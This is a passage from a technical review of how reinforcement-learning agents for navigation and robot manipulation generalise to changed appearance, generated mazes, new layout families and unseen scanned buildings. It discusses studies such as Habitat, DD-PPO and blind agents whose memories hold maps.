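VIGOR beats the best earlier method by a small margin in the control suite and a large one on the robot arm, but its performance still depends heavily on how the scene looks. On the two arm tasks that Park and colleagues examined most closely, its return fell from 332 on the easy level to 146 on the extreme one.

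VIGOR's developers describe its robustness as independent of the kind of augmentation used in training, since three kinds all worked well on average. But their results for each type of distraction suggest that it still matters how well the variety in training matches the change at test time. A version trained with random filters, which mainly alter colour, coped well with new colours, but its performance dropped sharply with background videos. SimGRL, an earlier method that trains with random images blended into the background, beat VIGOR on the hard videos. Every method's performance also dropped sharply when the team rotated the camera, which none of the agents had experienced in training.

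Current robot policies often start from a large pretrained network, which might be expected to help. In *How Representational Priors Shape Generalization in World Action Models*, Chun, Jeong and Kim (2026) studied policies built on image and video generators. They took 40 clean simulator states and rendered each under different lighting, backgrounds, camera views and sensor noise, producing 1,200 altered images. Each altered image shows the same situation as its clean original and calls for the same action. They explicitly excluded changes in language understanding, how tasks are composed and what actions mean.

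The policies themselves learned from demonstrations, not from reward. Their success rates under each kind of change, in per cent, depended heavily on the network they started from:

| Starting network | Camera | Background | Light | Sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2, a video generator | 16.4 | 53.7 | 78.2 | 37.7 |
| FLUX.2, an image editor | 77.6 | 84.9 | 98.5 | 94.9 |
| FLUX.2 design, no pretraining | 65.3 | 56.8 | 71.4 | 62.0 |

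Chun and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. When a scene's look changes, a network's features shift, and they measured what share of that shift lies in directions that the clean scenes never use. If most of it does, a policy can ignore that part without losing information it needs to tell scenes apart. Across nine starting networks, a higher share before policy training was correlated with more robust policies afterwards.

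Changes in appearance now barely affect some policies, at least on simple tasks. *RoboLab* (2026) tested generalist manipulation policies on two basic tasks and reports that they succeeded 90–100% of the time under changed lighting, and that their success fell by less than 5% with new backgrounds and table textures.

None of these robots has to navigate a building. In tabletop and walking tasks, an agent can ignore the background completely, but in a house it navigates partly by the walls and floors, so it is harder to ignore their appearance without losing track of the space.

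### The same test in navigation

In navigation, the closest match to this design is *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026). The study used five simulated houses, each with one goal object in a fixed place: a bed in three, a fridge in one and a television in one. Each agent trained in a single house. The researchers then made altered versions of that house and checked in the simulator that the agent could reach the same floor positions and that the number of goal objects had not changed. Every test used the same 25 starting poses, at positions held out from training.

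These are the success rates, in per cent, for four of the eight agent types. PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning method without a world model. "Augmented" PPO was trained with random changes to brightness, contrast and colour. DINOv2 is an image encoder pretrained on a large image collection, and the agent used it without training it further.

| What changed | PPO | PPO, augmented | TD-MPC2 | TD-MPC2 with DINOv2 |
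|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| Small clutter | 93 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| Lighting | 93 | 93 | 96 | 98 |
| Sky | 75 | 87 | 93 | 98 |
| Other objects | 86 | 88 | 98 | 97 |
| Goal object (four houses) | 58 | 78 | 98 | 98 |
| Walls, floors and ceilings | 59 | 59 | 75 | 89 |
| Everything | 29 | 34 | 53 | 81 |

PPO's success rate thus fell by about two thirds in a house it had trained in, even though the bed or fridge hadn't moved. Augmentation seems to have helped when the sky or the goal object changed, but it did not help with new wall and floor materials, which random changes of brightness and hue don't reproduce. Srivastava and colleagues found no reliable overall benefit from augmentation after the full training time.

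The size of a visual change poorly predicted how much performance fell. In one house, swapping the bed for another model barely altered the overall colours in the image but lowered PPO's score by 41 points, while repainting the walls, floors and ceilings altered the colours enormously and lowered the score by 14.

The results also varied widely between houses. With everything changed, PPO still succeeded in 79% of episodes in the smallest house, while in another house no type of agent exceeded 50%. Each house had only one repaint, so we can't tell whether the house or the choice of materials caused the difference.

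A PointGoal experiment by Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues shows a similar weakness. They trained policies in one simulated photo studio, then tested them with the floor and background replaced by two plain colours and the geometry unchanged. Of eleven comparison methods, eight dropped by between 31 and 56 percentage points in success rate and three failed almost completely. The policy that used DINOv2 features fell from 82% to 43%.

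The success rate of the paper's own method fell only from 84% to 83%. The method pretrains its encoder on views from the same positions in scenes that look different, and uses laser distance readings to determine which views have similar geometry. It needs the laser only for this pretraining. The finished policy steers using an ordinary camera, its own speed, and the direction and distance of the goal. With new surroundings and a textured floor, however, the success rate dropped to 49%.

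Other studies degrade the camera image instead of repainting the scene. In *SpikingNav*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained object-goal agents with PPO and found that visual corruptions cut the success rate of a standard network from 31% to 8%. The success rate of their own network, whose units fire in pulses somewhat like nerve cells, fell from 34% to 14%. In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) corrupted the sensors of seven navigation agents in unseen buildings. Darkness combined with sensor noise lowered the success rate of one colour-only agent by about 31 points, while an agent that combined a depth-based map with a pretrained vision-language model kept 94% of its normal success on average. Several of these agents had no navigation training, so the results reflect differences between whole systems more than the effects of reinforcement learning.

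### What failure and success can show

If an agent performs worse when a scene looks different but the layout and goal are the same, its policy must depend on something about the scene's appearance. Repainting the scene tests this more cleanly than blurring or darkening it, which also removes information that any agent would need. Repaint results still need careful interpretation because, as Srivastava and colleagues point out, their agents may have used surfaces to work out where they were. That is a reasonable strategy if the agent stays in one house whose surfaces don't change, but it is a shortcut if the agent has to work elsewhere.

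Failure on these tests is therefore far more informative than Wu and colleagues' complaint suggests. An agent that fails when the wallpaper changes in a familiar house will probably also fail in an unfamiliar one, where the wallpaper is different too. The tests are also easy to produce, because one floor plan yields many altered versions, and they let researchers identify which change caused a failure. In instruction following, there is evidence that appearance causes much of the performance gap between familiar and new buildings.

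These tests also matter for robots that leave the simulator, because a real corridor can have the same shape as a simulated one but never quite the same light and surfaces. Zhalehmehrabi and colleagues ran their policy on a real robot without retraining it. It succeeded in 60% of indoor trials and 40% of outdoor ones, though there were only ten trials in total. Such tests are easy to run on real hardware. *Mask World Model* (2026) describes one for robot arms trained on demonstrations, in which the researchers changed the tablecloth, adjusted the lights and swapped objects for ones of another colour. Their method succeeded in 56.3% of trials under new lighting and 42.5% with new object colours.

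Success on these tests proves much less. The agent that still reached its goal in 81% of episodes after all the visual changes had trained in one house with the goal in one place. It could have stored the way to the bed and learned to recognise its position from the shapes of rooms instead of their colours. The test cannot distinguish such an agent from one that searches for a bed. Srivastava and colleagues therefore do not extend their conclusions to unseen layouts or varied goals.

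The swapped bed comes closest to a test of concept transfer, because the new bed is a different instance of the same category. PPO's score fell to 58%, which suggests that it had learned to recognise one particular bed. The two TD-MPC2 agents scored 98%, but they could have done so without recognising the new bed, because it stood where the old one had been and the episode ended automatically once the agent was near enough with the bed in view. Testing whether such an agent can search requires moving the walls. Researchers who did this in mazes found agents that coped with new textures but failed on new maps.

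## Tests on generated mazes and other generated layouts

Mazes are the easiest scenes to rearrange, because a program can generate one for each episode from rules and random numbers (procedural generation). Stored routes are useless in a new maze, so generated mazes are well suited to testing layout transfer, provided the agent hasn't already seen the test mazes, as it often has when the mazes are small.

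### Counting mazes

Many maze experiments use perfect mazes, which have exactly one path between any two cells and therefore no loops. OEIS's *Number of spanning trees in n X n grid*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists how many perfect mazes fit on a square grid. Suppose there are *M* possible mazes and training draws *k* of them at random, with every maze equally likely at each draw. The expected share of mazes that never come up in training is

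$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{k}$$

With 1,000 training draws this gives:

| Grid of cells | Perfect mazes | Share unseen after 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 192 | 0.5% |
| 4×4 | 100,352 | 99.0% |
| 5×5 | 557,568,000 | 99.9998% |

On the 3×3 grid, training covers all but about one of the 192 mazes. An agent that memorised a route for each training maze would pass almost any test, even if the experimenter generated the test mazes separately. On the 5×5 grid, an agent that memorised routes this way would almost never be tested on a maze from its training.

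Papers measure mazes in different ways, so it is easy to miscount how many distinct layouts a test can contain. *Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (2021) counts each wall as a square, so its "5×5" maze is a 3×3 grid of cells with only 192 possible layouts. Counting start and goal positions can also inflate the total. A 3×3 grid has 72 ordered pairs of start and goal, which turns 192 mazes into 13,824 tasks, but an agent given a new pair may have already trained on that maze. *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by removing duplicate layouts, regardless of start and goal, before dividing its mazes into training and test sets.

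However, a large number of mazes doesn't guarantee much variety. Every perfect maze on a 5×5 grid has 24 of 40 possible passages open and contains no loops. Closing one passage and opening another can produce a new maze that is almost identical to a training maze. In *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) provide a filter that removes such near-copies, along with several generators that produce mazes with different structures. One generator, percolation, opens each passage independently with a fixed probability, so it can produce loops and sealed-off areas, which perfect mazes never have. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (2024) uses this difference to test networks that solve pictures of mazes. The networks were trained on 50,000 perfect 5×5 mazes, so adding a single passage to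 such a maze creates a loop, a feature absent from their training data.

### Finding the goal a second time

An agent can eventually find the goal in a small maze by wandering, so reaching it once is weak evidence that the agent has learned anything about the layout. Mirowski and colleagues therefore restarted their agents elsewhere in the same maze each time they reached the goal, so that they had to find it again. When the goal's position changed between episodes, one of their best agents took 14.0 seconds to find it the first time in the small maze and 7.1 seconds on average after that. In the large maze the times were 15.4 and 15.0 seconds, so having found the goal before barely helped. The agent had trained in these mazes, and Mirowski and colleagues expected generated mazes to demand more of its memory.

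Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, tried this with a simplified version of the same agent. They generated 1,100 mazes and set 100 aside for testing. An episode lasted 1,200 steps, and the agent earned 10 points whenever it reached the goal. Small rewards scattered through the maze, which they call apples, encouraged it to explore. They made the task harder in five stages:

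| Stage | Start | Goal | Map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Near-shortest paths |
| 2 | Random | Fixed | Fixed | Near-shortest paths |
| 3 | Fixed | Random | Fixed | Faster after the first find, but with detours |
| 4 | Random | Random | Fixed | Faster after the first find, but with detours |
| 5 | Random | Random | Random | No faster after the first find |

They used two measures. The first, which comes from Mirowski and colleagues, is the latency ratio. Let *τ*<sub>i</sub> be the step at which the agent reaches the goal for the *i*-th time, and *N* the number of times it does so in the episode. The ratio compares the time of the first find with the average time of the later ones:

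$$\text{Latency ratio} = \frac{(N-1)\,\tau_1}{\tau_N - \tau_1}$$

For example, an agent that reaches the goal at steps 400, 500, 620 and 700 takes 400 steps the first time and 100 on average after that, so its ratio is 4. An agent that searches from scratch every time has a ratio of about 1. The ratio is informative only when the goal moves between episodes. If the goal stays put, an agent can learn its position in training and reach it quickly the first time.

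The second measure, distance inefficiency, covers only the trips after the first find. Let *d*<sub>i</sub> be the distance the agent travels between its *i*-th arrival and the next, and *p*<sub>i</sub> the approximate length of the shortest path for that trip:

$$\text{Distance inefficiency} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} d_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} p_i}$$

A value of 1 means that the agent took the shortest path every time.

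On the 100 unseen mazes, the agent still reached goals, and it collected more reward after training on 100 mazes than on 10. Training on 500 or 1,000 mazes brought no significant further gain. Neither measure showed any sign that the agent used what it learned during its first search of a maze to find the goal again. Dhiman and colleagues suspect that it had learned an average way of exploring, and that 100 mazes provided enough variety for this. The agent did handle new textures. It had trained with random wall textures, and its results barely changed when the team removed them.

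The stage 5 result in the table comes from ten of the 1,000 training mazes, and the latency ratio was close to 1 there too, so the agent didn't use map information even in mazes it had trained in. It seems never to have learned to use it when it had to train in 1,000 mazes at once. The paper instead describes a failure to transfer the use of map information to unseen maps, which would mean the agent had learned the skill but couldn't apply it in new mazes.

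Dhiman and colleagues also tested the agent on two simple maps, each with two routes to the goal. On the first, a square loop, it took the shorter route 50.4% of the time (±12.8), because it set off in whatever direction it was facing. On the second, where its initial direction didn't determine the route, it took the shorter one 42.6% of the time (±35.1). That error range runs from about 8% to 78%, so the result rules out very little. Both maps may also have been unfair to the agent. Its training mazes came from a depth-first search generator, which normally produces mazes without loops, so the agent would rarely if ever have had to choose between two routes to the goal.

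### How many levels it takes

Cobbe and colleagues measured how the generalisation gap changes with the number of training levels, using far more levels than earlier studies. Their main environment, CoinRun, is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to a coin at the far right of each level. They also built RandomMazes, whose mazes range in size from 3 to 25. The agent sees only the 9×9 patch of squares around it and has 500 steps to reach the goal.

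These are the percentages of levels that agents with the same type of image network solved. The maze agents also had a recurrent memory.

| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new | Mazes, training | Mazes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
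| 128,000 | – | – | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

In CoinRun the gap nearly disappears at 4,000 levels. In the mazes it is still 12 points at 16,000 levels, and Cobbe and colleagues call it sizeable even at 20,000. It closes only at about 128,000. The gap also depends on the network. In CoinRun at 4,000 levels, a smaller, older network still had a gap of 12 points, compared with about 2 for the network in the table.

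CoinRun levels vary in both appearance and layout, so its gap reflects both. Appearance probably accounts for part of it, because covering random rectangles of the image with random colours improved results on new levels. The mazes are visually plain, so their gap is better evidence about layout.

The maze averages may still overstate how well the agents generalise, because they include very small mazes. Since walls take up squares in RandomMazes, a maze of size 5 is probably a 3×3 grid of cells with 192 possible layouts. A training set of 16,000 levels would contain nearly all of these many times over. The agent's window also covers all of a small maze, so the agent doesn't need to remember anything. The gap for large mazes alone is presumably wider than the average in the table.

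Cobbe and colleagues also tested ways to reduce overfitting in agents trained on just 500 CoinRun levels. Making the agents' actions more random during training helped more than any of the standard methods they tried, such as penalising large network weights. This fits the idea that the agents were replaying routes, since random actions keep knocking an agent off its route. But Cobbe and colleagues cite earlier experiments in small grid mazes where adding randomness often failed to prevent memorising.

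With enough mazes, reinforcement learning can produce a policy that works as well in new mazes as in old ones, at least when both come from the same generator. Dhiman and colleagues used no more than 1,000 mazes, far fewer than agents needed in RandomMazes. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Dhiman's agent had a first-person 3D view, while Cobbe's saw a flat map from above. RandomMazes also ends the episode when the agent first reaches the goal, so it can't test whether the agent would find its way back.

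### Memorised trajectories

We can't tell from the gap alone what an agent has memorised. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment in which the agent could memorise hardly anything but routes. They used the Maze game from ProcGen, a benchmark of 16 games with generated levels, and hid both the walls and the goal. The agent saw only a green spot marking its position. It had a recurrent memory and trained on 128 mazes with fixed colours.

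An agent in this situation can still succeed by memorising:

1. It tries to move, and if the spot stays put, there must be a wall in the way.
2. After a few moves, the pattern of blocked and open squares reveals which of the 128 mazes it is in.
3. It then follows the route it has stored for that maze.

The agent reached the goal in 85% of episodes in the training mazes, but in new mazes it did no better than the random policy it started with.

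The hidden maze had no irrelevant visual detail, such as backgrounds or textures, for the agent to overfit, yet the agent failed completely in new layouts. Results from the ordinary Maze game, where the walls are visible, also suggest that ignoring irrelevant detail is not enough to generalise to new layouts. IDAAC, a method designed to make policies ignore irrelevant features, raised the test score in BigFish, another ProcGen game, from 2.9 to 18.5, but agents solved new mazes 56% of the time with or without it.

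Zisselman and colleagues also found that exploration transferred to new mazes better than goal-seeking did. They rewarded one agent only for reaching positions that looked unlike those it had already visited in the episode. After training on 200 mazes, its score dropped by 2% to 20% in new mazes, depending on the settings, compared with 39% for an agent trained to reach the goal. An agent can memorise the route to a fixed reward in each training maze, whereas the exploring agent had to cover the whole maze.

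They then combined the two skills. Ten goal-seeking policies vote on each action, and if at least six agree, the agent takes that action. If they don't, it explores for a random number of steps and then lets them vote again. These are the success rates after training on 200 mazes:

| Agent | Training mazes | New mazes |
|---|---|---|
| One policy | 91% | 56% |
| One policy with memory | 95% | 54% |
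| Ten policies, random actions when they disagree | 93% | 62% |
| Ten policies, learned exploration when they disagree | 96% | 83% |

Adding memory to a single goal-seeking policy slightly helped it in the training mazes and slightly hurt it in the new ones. Most of the improvement over one policy comes from the learned exploration, since replacing that exploration with random actions gives a gain of only six points. This matches the zookeeper example of Ghosh and colleagues, in which an agent unsure of what it has memorised does better to look around.

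Still, exploring a maze may require less understanding than it appears to. Zisselman and colleagues compared their exploring agent with the right-hand rule, which is to always keep a wall on the right. With memory, the agent reached over 90% of the rule's score. Following the rule takes a walker to every part of a perfect maze without learning or a map. A high success rate in unseen perfect mazes could therefore come from following walls, as Mirowski and colleagues suspected of their memoryless agent. Researchers can test for this fairly easily by reporting the rule's own score, adding loops in which a wall-follower can circle forever, or using the latency ratio, which should stay near 1 for an agent that only follows walls.

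### New kinds of layout

In most of these experiments, the same generator produced the training and test mazes. A test on a different family of layouts is stronger, because the policy can no longer rely on regularities of the training generator, such as corridors of a certain width.

Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Specialization*, did this with a simulated wheeled robot. It has a laser scanner instead of a camera, so appearance plays no part, and it receives the direction and distance of its goal. They used four generators:

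- The sparse generator scatters obstacles across open space.
- The maze generator builds right-angled corridors and then removes some walls to create loops.
- The graph generator joins random points by corridors that meet at irregular angles.
- The tile generator fits small tiles together under rules about which may be neighbours, producing warehouses, caverns, labyrinths and fields of obstacles.

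A separate specialist policy trained on each family, and a combined policy trained on all four. Each policy trained for 100 million steps, with new maps appearing throughout training. The table shows success rates in per cent on 1,000 test maps per family, averaged over three training runs.

| Trained on | Sparse | Maze | Graph | Tile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 99.5 | 3.3 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 50.7 |
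| Maze | 84.6 | 75.1 | 65.5 | 41.9 | 66.8 |
| Graph | 93.6 | 50.9 | 96.9 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Tile | 98.7 | 58.9 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 86.1 |
| All four | 99.1 | 76.7 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

The sparse specialist was nearly perfect on new sparse maps, but in mazes it drove straight at the goal and hit a wall in 96.7% of episodes. A test on sparse maps alone would have missed this failure. The maze specialist rarely crashed, but it had learned to move fast along corridors, so in open space it overshot the goal and circled it until time ran out. It succeeded on only 41.9% of the tile maps, fewer than the sparse specialist, which shows that training on the hardest family does not guarantee success on easier ones.

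The combined policy saw each family about a quarter as often as that family's specialist did, yet on every family it beat the specialist or came within half a point of it. Jestel and colleagues conclude that diverse generators are essential for generalisation. Their result supports this for new maps from the four families, but not for a fifth kind of layout, because the combined policy had trained on every family in the test. They could check this by training on three families and testing on the fourth. The tile specialist comes closest to such a test, since its training maps were the most varied of any single generator. It transferred well to sparse and graph maps but reached only 58.9% in mazes, although some of its training maps were labyrinths.

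In a second experiment, the researchers gave the combined policy a memory, a planner or both. The planner uses the true map to calculate a short path to the goal, then gives the policy the directions of the path's next five half-metre segments. For comparison, the researchers ran a simple hand-written controller that follows the planner's path at 1 metre per second.

| Controller | Maze | Tile | Mean of all four |
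|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 70.3 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Policy with memory | 81.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Policy with planner | 98.8 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| Policy with both | 97.0 | 97.6 | 98.3 |
| Hand-written controller with planner | 96.8 | 92.5 | 96.8 |

The planner makes the largest difference because it finds the route for the robot. The robot then only has to follow that route without hitting anything, and the hand-written controller does this nearly as well as the learned policy, with no training. The learned policies' advantage is speed. They can drive at up to 3 metres per second and slow down before tight passages, whereas the controller's success fell to 24.9% when its speed was raised to 2 metres per second. The 98.9% is therefore evidence about driving, and the 90.2% and 93.5% are better evidence of how well the policies cope with unknown layouts.

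In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) changed the structure and the task together. The agent practised goals it set for itself in small four-room grids, then had 20 episodes to adapt to each of 14 other tasks, using its memory but no further training. Its mean return was 0.75 on a task of unlocking a door, 0.14 on a standard four-room task where random actions earned 0.02, and 0.01 on a task with a locked room. Because structure and task both changed, it is unclear which caused the difficulty, but the scores suggest that transfer to new structures is still uneven even with time to adapt.

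### Mazes compared with houses

Wu and colleagues were right that mazes leave out much of what matters in a house. A random maze has no stoves or beds to recognise. It also has no typical arrangement of rooms, so it can't test whether an agent has learned how people organise buildings.

But a large maze can require more memory than a house. The houses in House3D averaged 8.9 rooms, and an agent can often see most of a room from its doorway. The largest of Cobbe's mazes is probably a 13×13 grid, with 169 cells to keep track of and many dead ends. An agent that forgets which turns it has tried can wander for a long time.

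Jestel and colleagues' results support this. Memory raised success by nearly 11 points in mazes, but by less than 3 on the tile maps, which include warehouses, and by less than 1 on the graph maps. They saw the same problem on a real robot in a maze-like room. The combined policy without memory drove into a dead end, came out, drove into it again and never reached the goal. The policy with memory entered that dead end once, briefly explored another, and then drove to the goal. These were demonstrations with no success rates.

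Small mazes are a weak test mainly because of their size. If an agent solves large, unseen mazes with loops, and returns to the goal faster than it first found it, it has shown that it can transfer what it learned to new layouts. But failing in such a maze doesn't mean that the agent would fail in an ordinary flat, which has more visual detail and requires less memory. Programs can also generate furnished houses, so that tests include the objects and rooms that mazes lack.

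### What a few layouts can show

Researchers still use small sets of layouts. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026) uses 20 training layouts and 10 test layouts of FourRooms, a 19×19 grid divided into four rooms. The layouts differ only in the positions of the doorways and the goal. If each wall between two rooms is eight squares long, there are 4,096 ways to place the four doorways, all with the same basic structure.

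The study compared a single policy trained on the whole task with an agent that combined two learned skills, walking to a given square within a room and crossing a doorway. The combined agent succeeded in 55.5% of test episodes and the single policy in 2.0%, even though both had the coordinates of the doorways.

Much of that difference comes from help that the single policy didn't get. For each layout, the combined agent was given a handwritten plan listing which doorways to cross and in what order. As with the planner on Jestel's robot, the agent didn't have to find the route itself, so the experiment is evidence that the two skills work in new layouts when the route is given. The single policy succeeded only when the goal was in its starting room. It may have memorised routes through its 20 training layouts, or it may never have learned to leave the first room, and the test score alone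 isn't enough to tell which.

Ten layouts are enough to detect a difference of more than 50 percentage points, but too few to estimate how often an agent would succeed in new layouts generally. Nouri and colleagues trained each agent 20 times and ran 50 episodes per layout. The 50 episodes in a layout are probably identical, because the agent always starts in the same place, its moves have no random element, and the tested policy always makes the same choice in the same situation. The two success rates would then amount to 111 and 4 successes out of 200 combinations of training run and layout.

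The 6.9-point margin for the combined agent reflects variation between training runs, all tested on the same ten layouts. If an agent can solve 55% of all possible layouts, its score on ten random ones will typically be off by about 16 points in either direction, because some sets of ten are easier than others. Testing on more layouts reduces this error, but running more episodes in the same layouts doesn't. New layouts are easy to generate in a grid world, but real buildings are much harder to obtain.

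## Tests in unseen buildings when the goal is a position

By 2018, researchers had two large collections of real buildings scanned for use in simulators, Gibson with 572 and Matterport3D with 90. Each scan reproduces one building's own walls, furniture and surfaces, so a held-out building has new objects as well as a new layout. In House3D, by contrast, the training and test houses probably shared furniture.

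Most simulators at the time worked with one collection and one task, which made results hard to compare. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) presented *Habitat*, a simulator that could load several collections and produce thousands of images per second, compared with about 300 for House3D. They kept training, validation and test buildings apart, as some earlier studies had. For Matterport3D they used the published division, and for Gibson they rated the scans by hand and kept 106. An annual competition, the Habitat Challenge, helped to make held-out buildings the normal test. In 2019 it supplied 72 Gibson buildings for training and ranked agents by their results in other buildings.

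### The PointGoal task

The agent starts at a random spot and receives the coordinates of its goal, such as 5 m north and 10 m east. It can step forward 0.25 m, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 0.2 m of the goal in at most 500 actions.

An idealised position sensor, called "GPS+Compass" in the papers, gives the agent its exact location and heading relative to where it started. The agent therefore always has the direction and straight-line distance to the goal, but the sensor doesn't show what lies in between. The agent may also have a colour camera, a depth camera, both or neither. Researchers call an agent with neither camera "blind".

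A trip with a clear straight line to the goal needs hardly any navigation. Savva and colleagues therefore divided the length of the shortest path by the straight-line distance and discarded most trips with a ratio below 1.1, which cut the share of nearly straight trips in Gibson from 37% to 10%. They found that scores looked inflated without this filtering. After it, a simple program that turns towards the goal and walks still succeeded on 23% of trips in Gibson and 12% in Matterport3D.

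### Learned agents and classical mapping

The classical approach in robotics is SLAM, short for simultaneous localisation and mapping. The robot builds a map while working out its own position on it, then plans a path. An earlier comparison had found that this beat learned agents, but those agents had trained for only 5 million steps. Savva and colleagues trained theirs for 75 million steps with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method from the repainting experiments. These are the results in unseen test buildings:

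| Agent | Gibson success | Gibson SPL | Matterport3D success | Matterport3D SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, blind | 62% | 0.42 | 35% | 0.25 |
| Learned, colour | 64% | 0.46 | 42% | 0.30 |
| Learned, colour and depth | 80% | 0.70 | 53% | 0.42 |
| Learned, depth | 89% | 0.79 | 69% | 0.54 |
| Classical SLAM, colour and depth | 62% | 0.51 | 47% | 0.39 |

The depth agent overtook the classical one after about 10 million training steps in Gibson and 30 million in Matterport3D, so a study that stopped at 5 million would have found the classical agent better.

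The agent with a colour camera did little better than the blind one, and adding colour to depth made results worse. Savva and colleagues suggest that the task only requires knowing where the free space is, which a depth image shows directly. Colour varies so much between houses that an agent can easily overfit to it.

Savva and colleagues also tested each agent on the collection it had not trained on. The agent with colour and depth, trained in Gibson, scored an SPL of 0.70 in new Gibson buildings and 0.53 in Matterport3D. The same kind of agent trained in Matterport3D scored only 0.42 there. Matterport3D has larger buildings and longer trips, so much of the Gibson agent's drop probably comes from a harder test rather than poor transfer. Savva and colleagues think Gibson's shorter trips also made it easier for agents to come across rewards early in training. They conclude that only agents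 with depth sensors generalise well from one collection to the other.

### Near-perfect scores after 2.5 billion steps

The agents were still improving after 75 million steps of training. In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) extended training to 2.5 billion steps, about 80 years at one step per second. They split the work across 64 graphics processors and finished in under three days. Each processor ran a copy of the policy in several buildings and calculated an adjustment to it, and then all the processors applied the average adjustment. Some buildings take much longer to simulate than others, so slow processors stopped collecting experience once 60% of the rest had finished.

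The best agent with each type of sensor got these results in the challenge's test buildings. All three agents also had the perfect position sensor.

| Sensor | Success | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| None (blind) | 94.7% | 0.676 |
| Colour camera | 97.7% | 0.920 |
| Depth camera | 98.0% | 0.948 |

The depth agent almost always reached the goal position, usually by a path close to the shortest one. Wijmans and colleagues say this "essentially 'solves'" the task for agents with a position sensor. They suspect the agent exploits regularities in how people lay out homes and offices.

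The result is less impressive given that most trips in the validation set were only 2 to 12 m long. SPL also penalises some mistakes only lightly, since an agent can stray by a metre on a 10 m trip and lose less than 10% of its score. A hand-designed agent that builds a map and plans over it, with no reinforcement learning, reached 97.6% success and an SPL of 0.89 in the test buildings, although the learned agent recovered from unexpected collisions more efficiently. A high score in unseen buildings therefore doesn't require learned knowledge of how buildings are laid out.

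The position sensor was essential. Without it, an agent with a colour camera scored an SPL of 0 after 100 million training steps and only 0.15 after 2.5 billion.

### Colour images and overfitting

*Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) tested whether an agent generalises better if it does not have to learn to see from scratch. The study used frozen networks already trained on standard vision tasks, such as estimating depth or surface curvature. Reinforcement learning trained only the policy, which received these networks' internal features instead of raw colour images.

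The researchers trained agents in just four buildings to make overfitting easy to spot. In those buildings, an agent with curvature features earned about the same reward as one trained from scratch on raw images. In new buildings, the agent with curvature features scored an SPL of 0.65. The agent trained from scratch scored 0.46, which was worse than an agent whose camera always showed the same image, so learning to use its camera had hurt its performance in new buildings.

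The networks in this comparison differed in more than the type of feature. The pretrained networks had learned from 4 million images of indoor scenes and were larger than the network the other agent trained from scratch. The experiment supports using pretrained vision, but it can't separate the benefit of curvature as a feature from the benefit of seeing more interiors.

Agents can learn to navigate to a position from raw colour images. The colour agent in the DD-PPO study reached 97.7% success, though Wijmans and colleagues found that training it in several hundred varied buildings was crucial.

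The mid-level study also found that agents trained on trips under 5 m did worse on trips over 5 m. SPL fell from 0.84 to 0.56 for agents using curvature features and from 0.70 to 0.33 for agents trained from scratch.

### Blind agents and the maps in their memory

The blind agent's 94.7% success in the DD-PPO study is puzzling, because it could not detect a wall before walking into it. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) investigated how such agents navigate. Their agent had no camera or touch sensor and received only the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start. Its memory was an ordinary recurrent network with no built-in map.

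The blind agent trained in 483 scanned buildings and was tested in 18 others from Matterport3D, with a generous limit of 2,000 steps. It succeeded in 95.1% of episodes with an SPL of 0.629. A depth agent from another study, trained on a larger collection, succeeded about as often (94.0%) but took shorter routes, with an SPL of 0.83.

The agent reached its goals mostly by following walls. It could infer a collision when a forward step moved it less than usual, and a simple classifier could tell from its memory, with 98% accuracy, whether the last step had hit something. But the agent was more efficient than a hand-coded program that walks towards the goal, follows any wall it hits, and always turns left or right according to which is the better way round. That program reached every goal, but with an SPL of only 0.46.

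The agent also needed a long memory. It almost never succeeded without memory, and its performance kept improving until its memory covered about the last 1,000 steps, in which it travelled 89 m on average.

#### Reading the memory

Wijmans and colleagues ran two experiments to find out what this memory contained. In the first, they let the agent reach its goal, then copied its final memory into a second blind agent trained to use such memories. The second agent made the same trip with an SPL of 0.85, compared with 0.629 for the first agent. It cut out detours and sometimes crossed space that the first agent had never entered. The memory was equally useful for the trip back.

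The fairest comparison is with second agents that started with an empty memory or a memory from an untrained network. The real memory raised SPL by 13 points over both (on a 100-point scale). The rest of the 22-point improvement must have other causes, one of which is that the researchers left out the 5% of trips on which the first agent had failed.

In the second experiment, they trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory:

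1. The agent completed a trip in a building, and the researchers saved the 3,072 numbers in its memory.
2. The decoding network turned these numbers into a grid seen from above, marking each square as free or blocked. It had to predict only squares within 2.5 m of the agent's path.
3. Training adjusted the decoder to match the true floor plan, but left the agent unchanged.
4. The researchers then tested the decoder on trips through buildings that neither it nor the agent had trained in.

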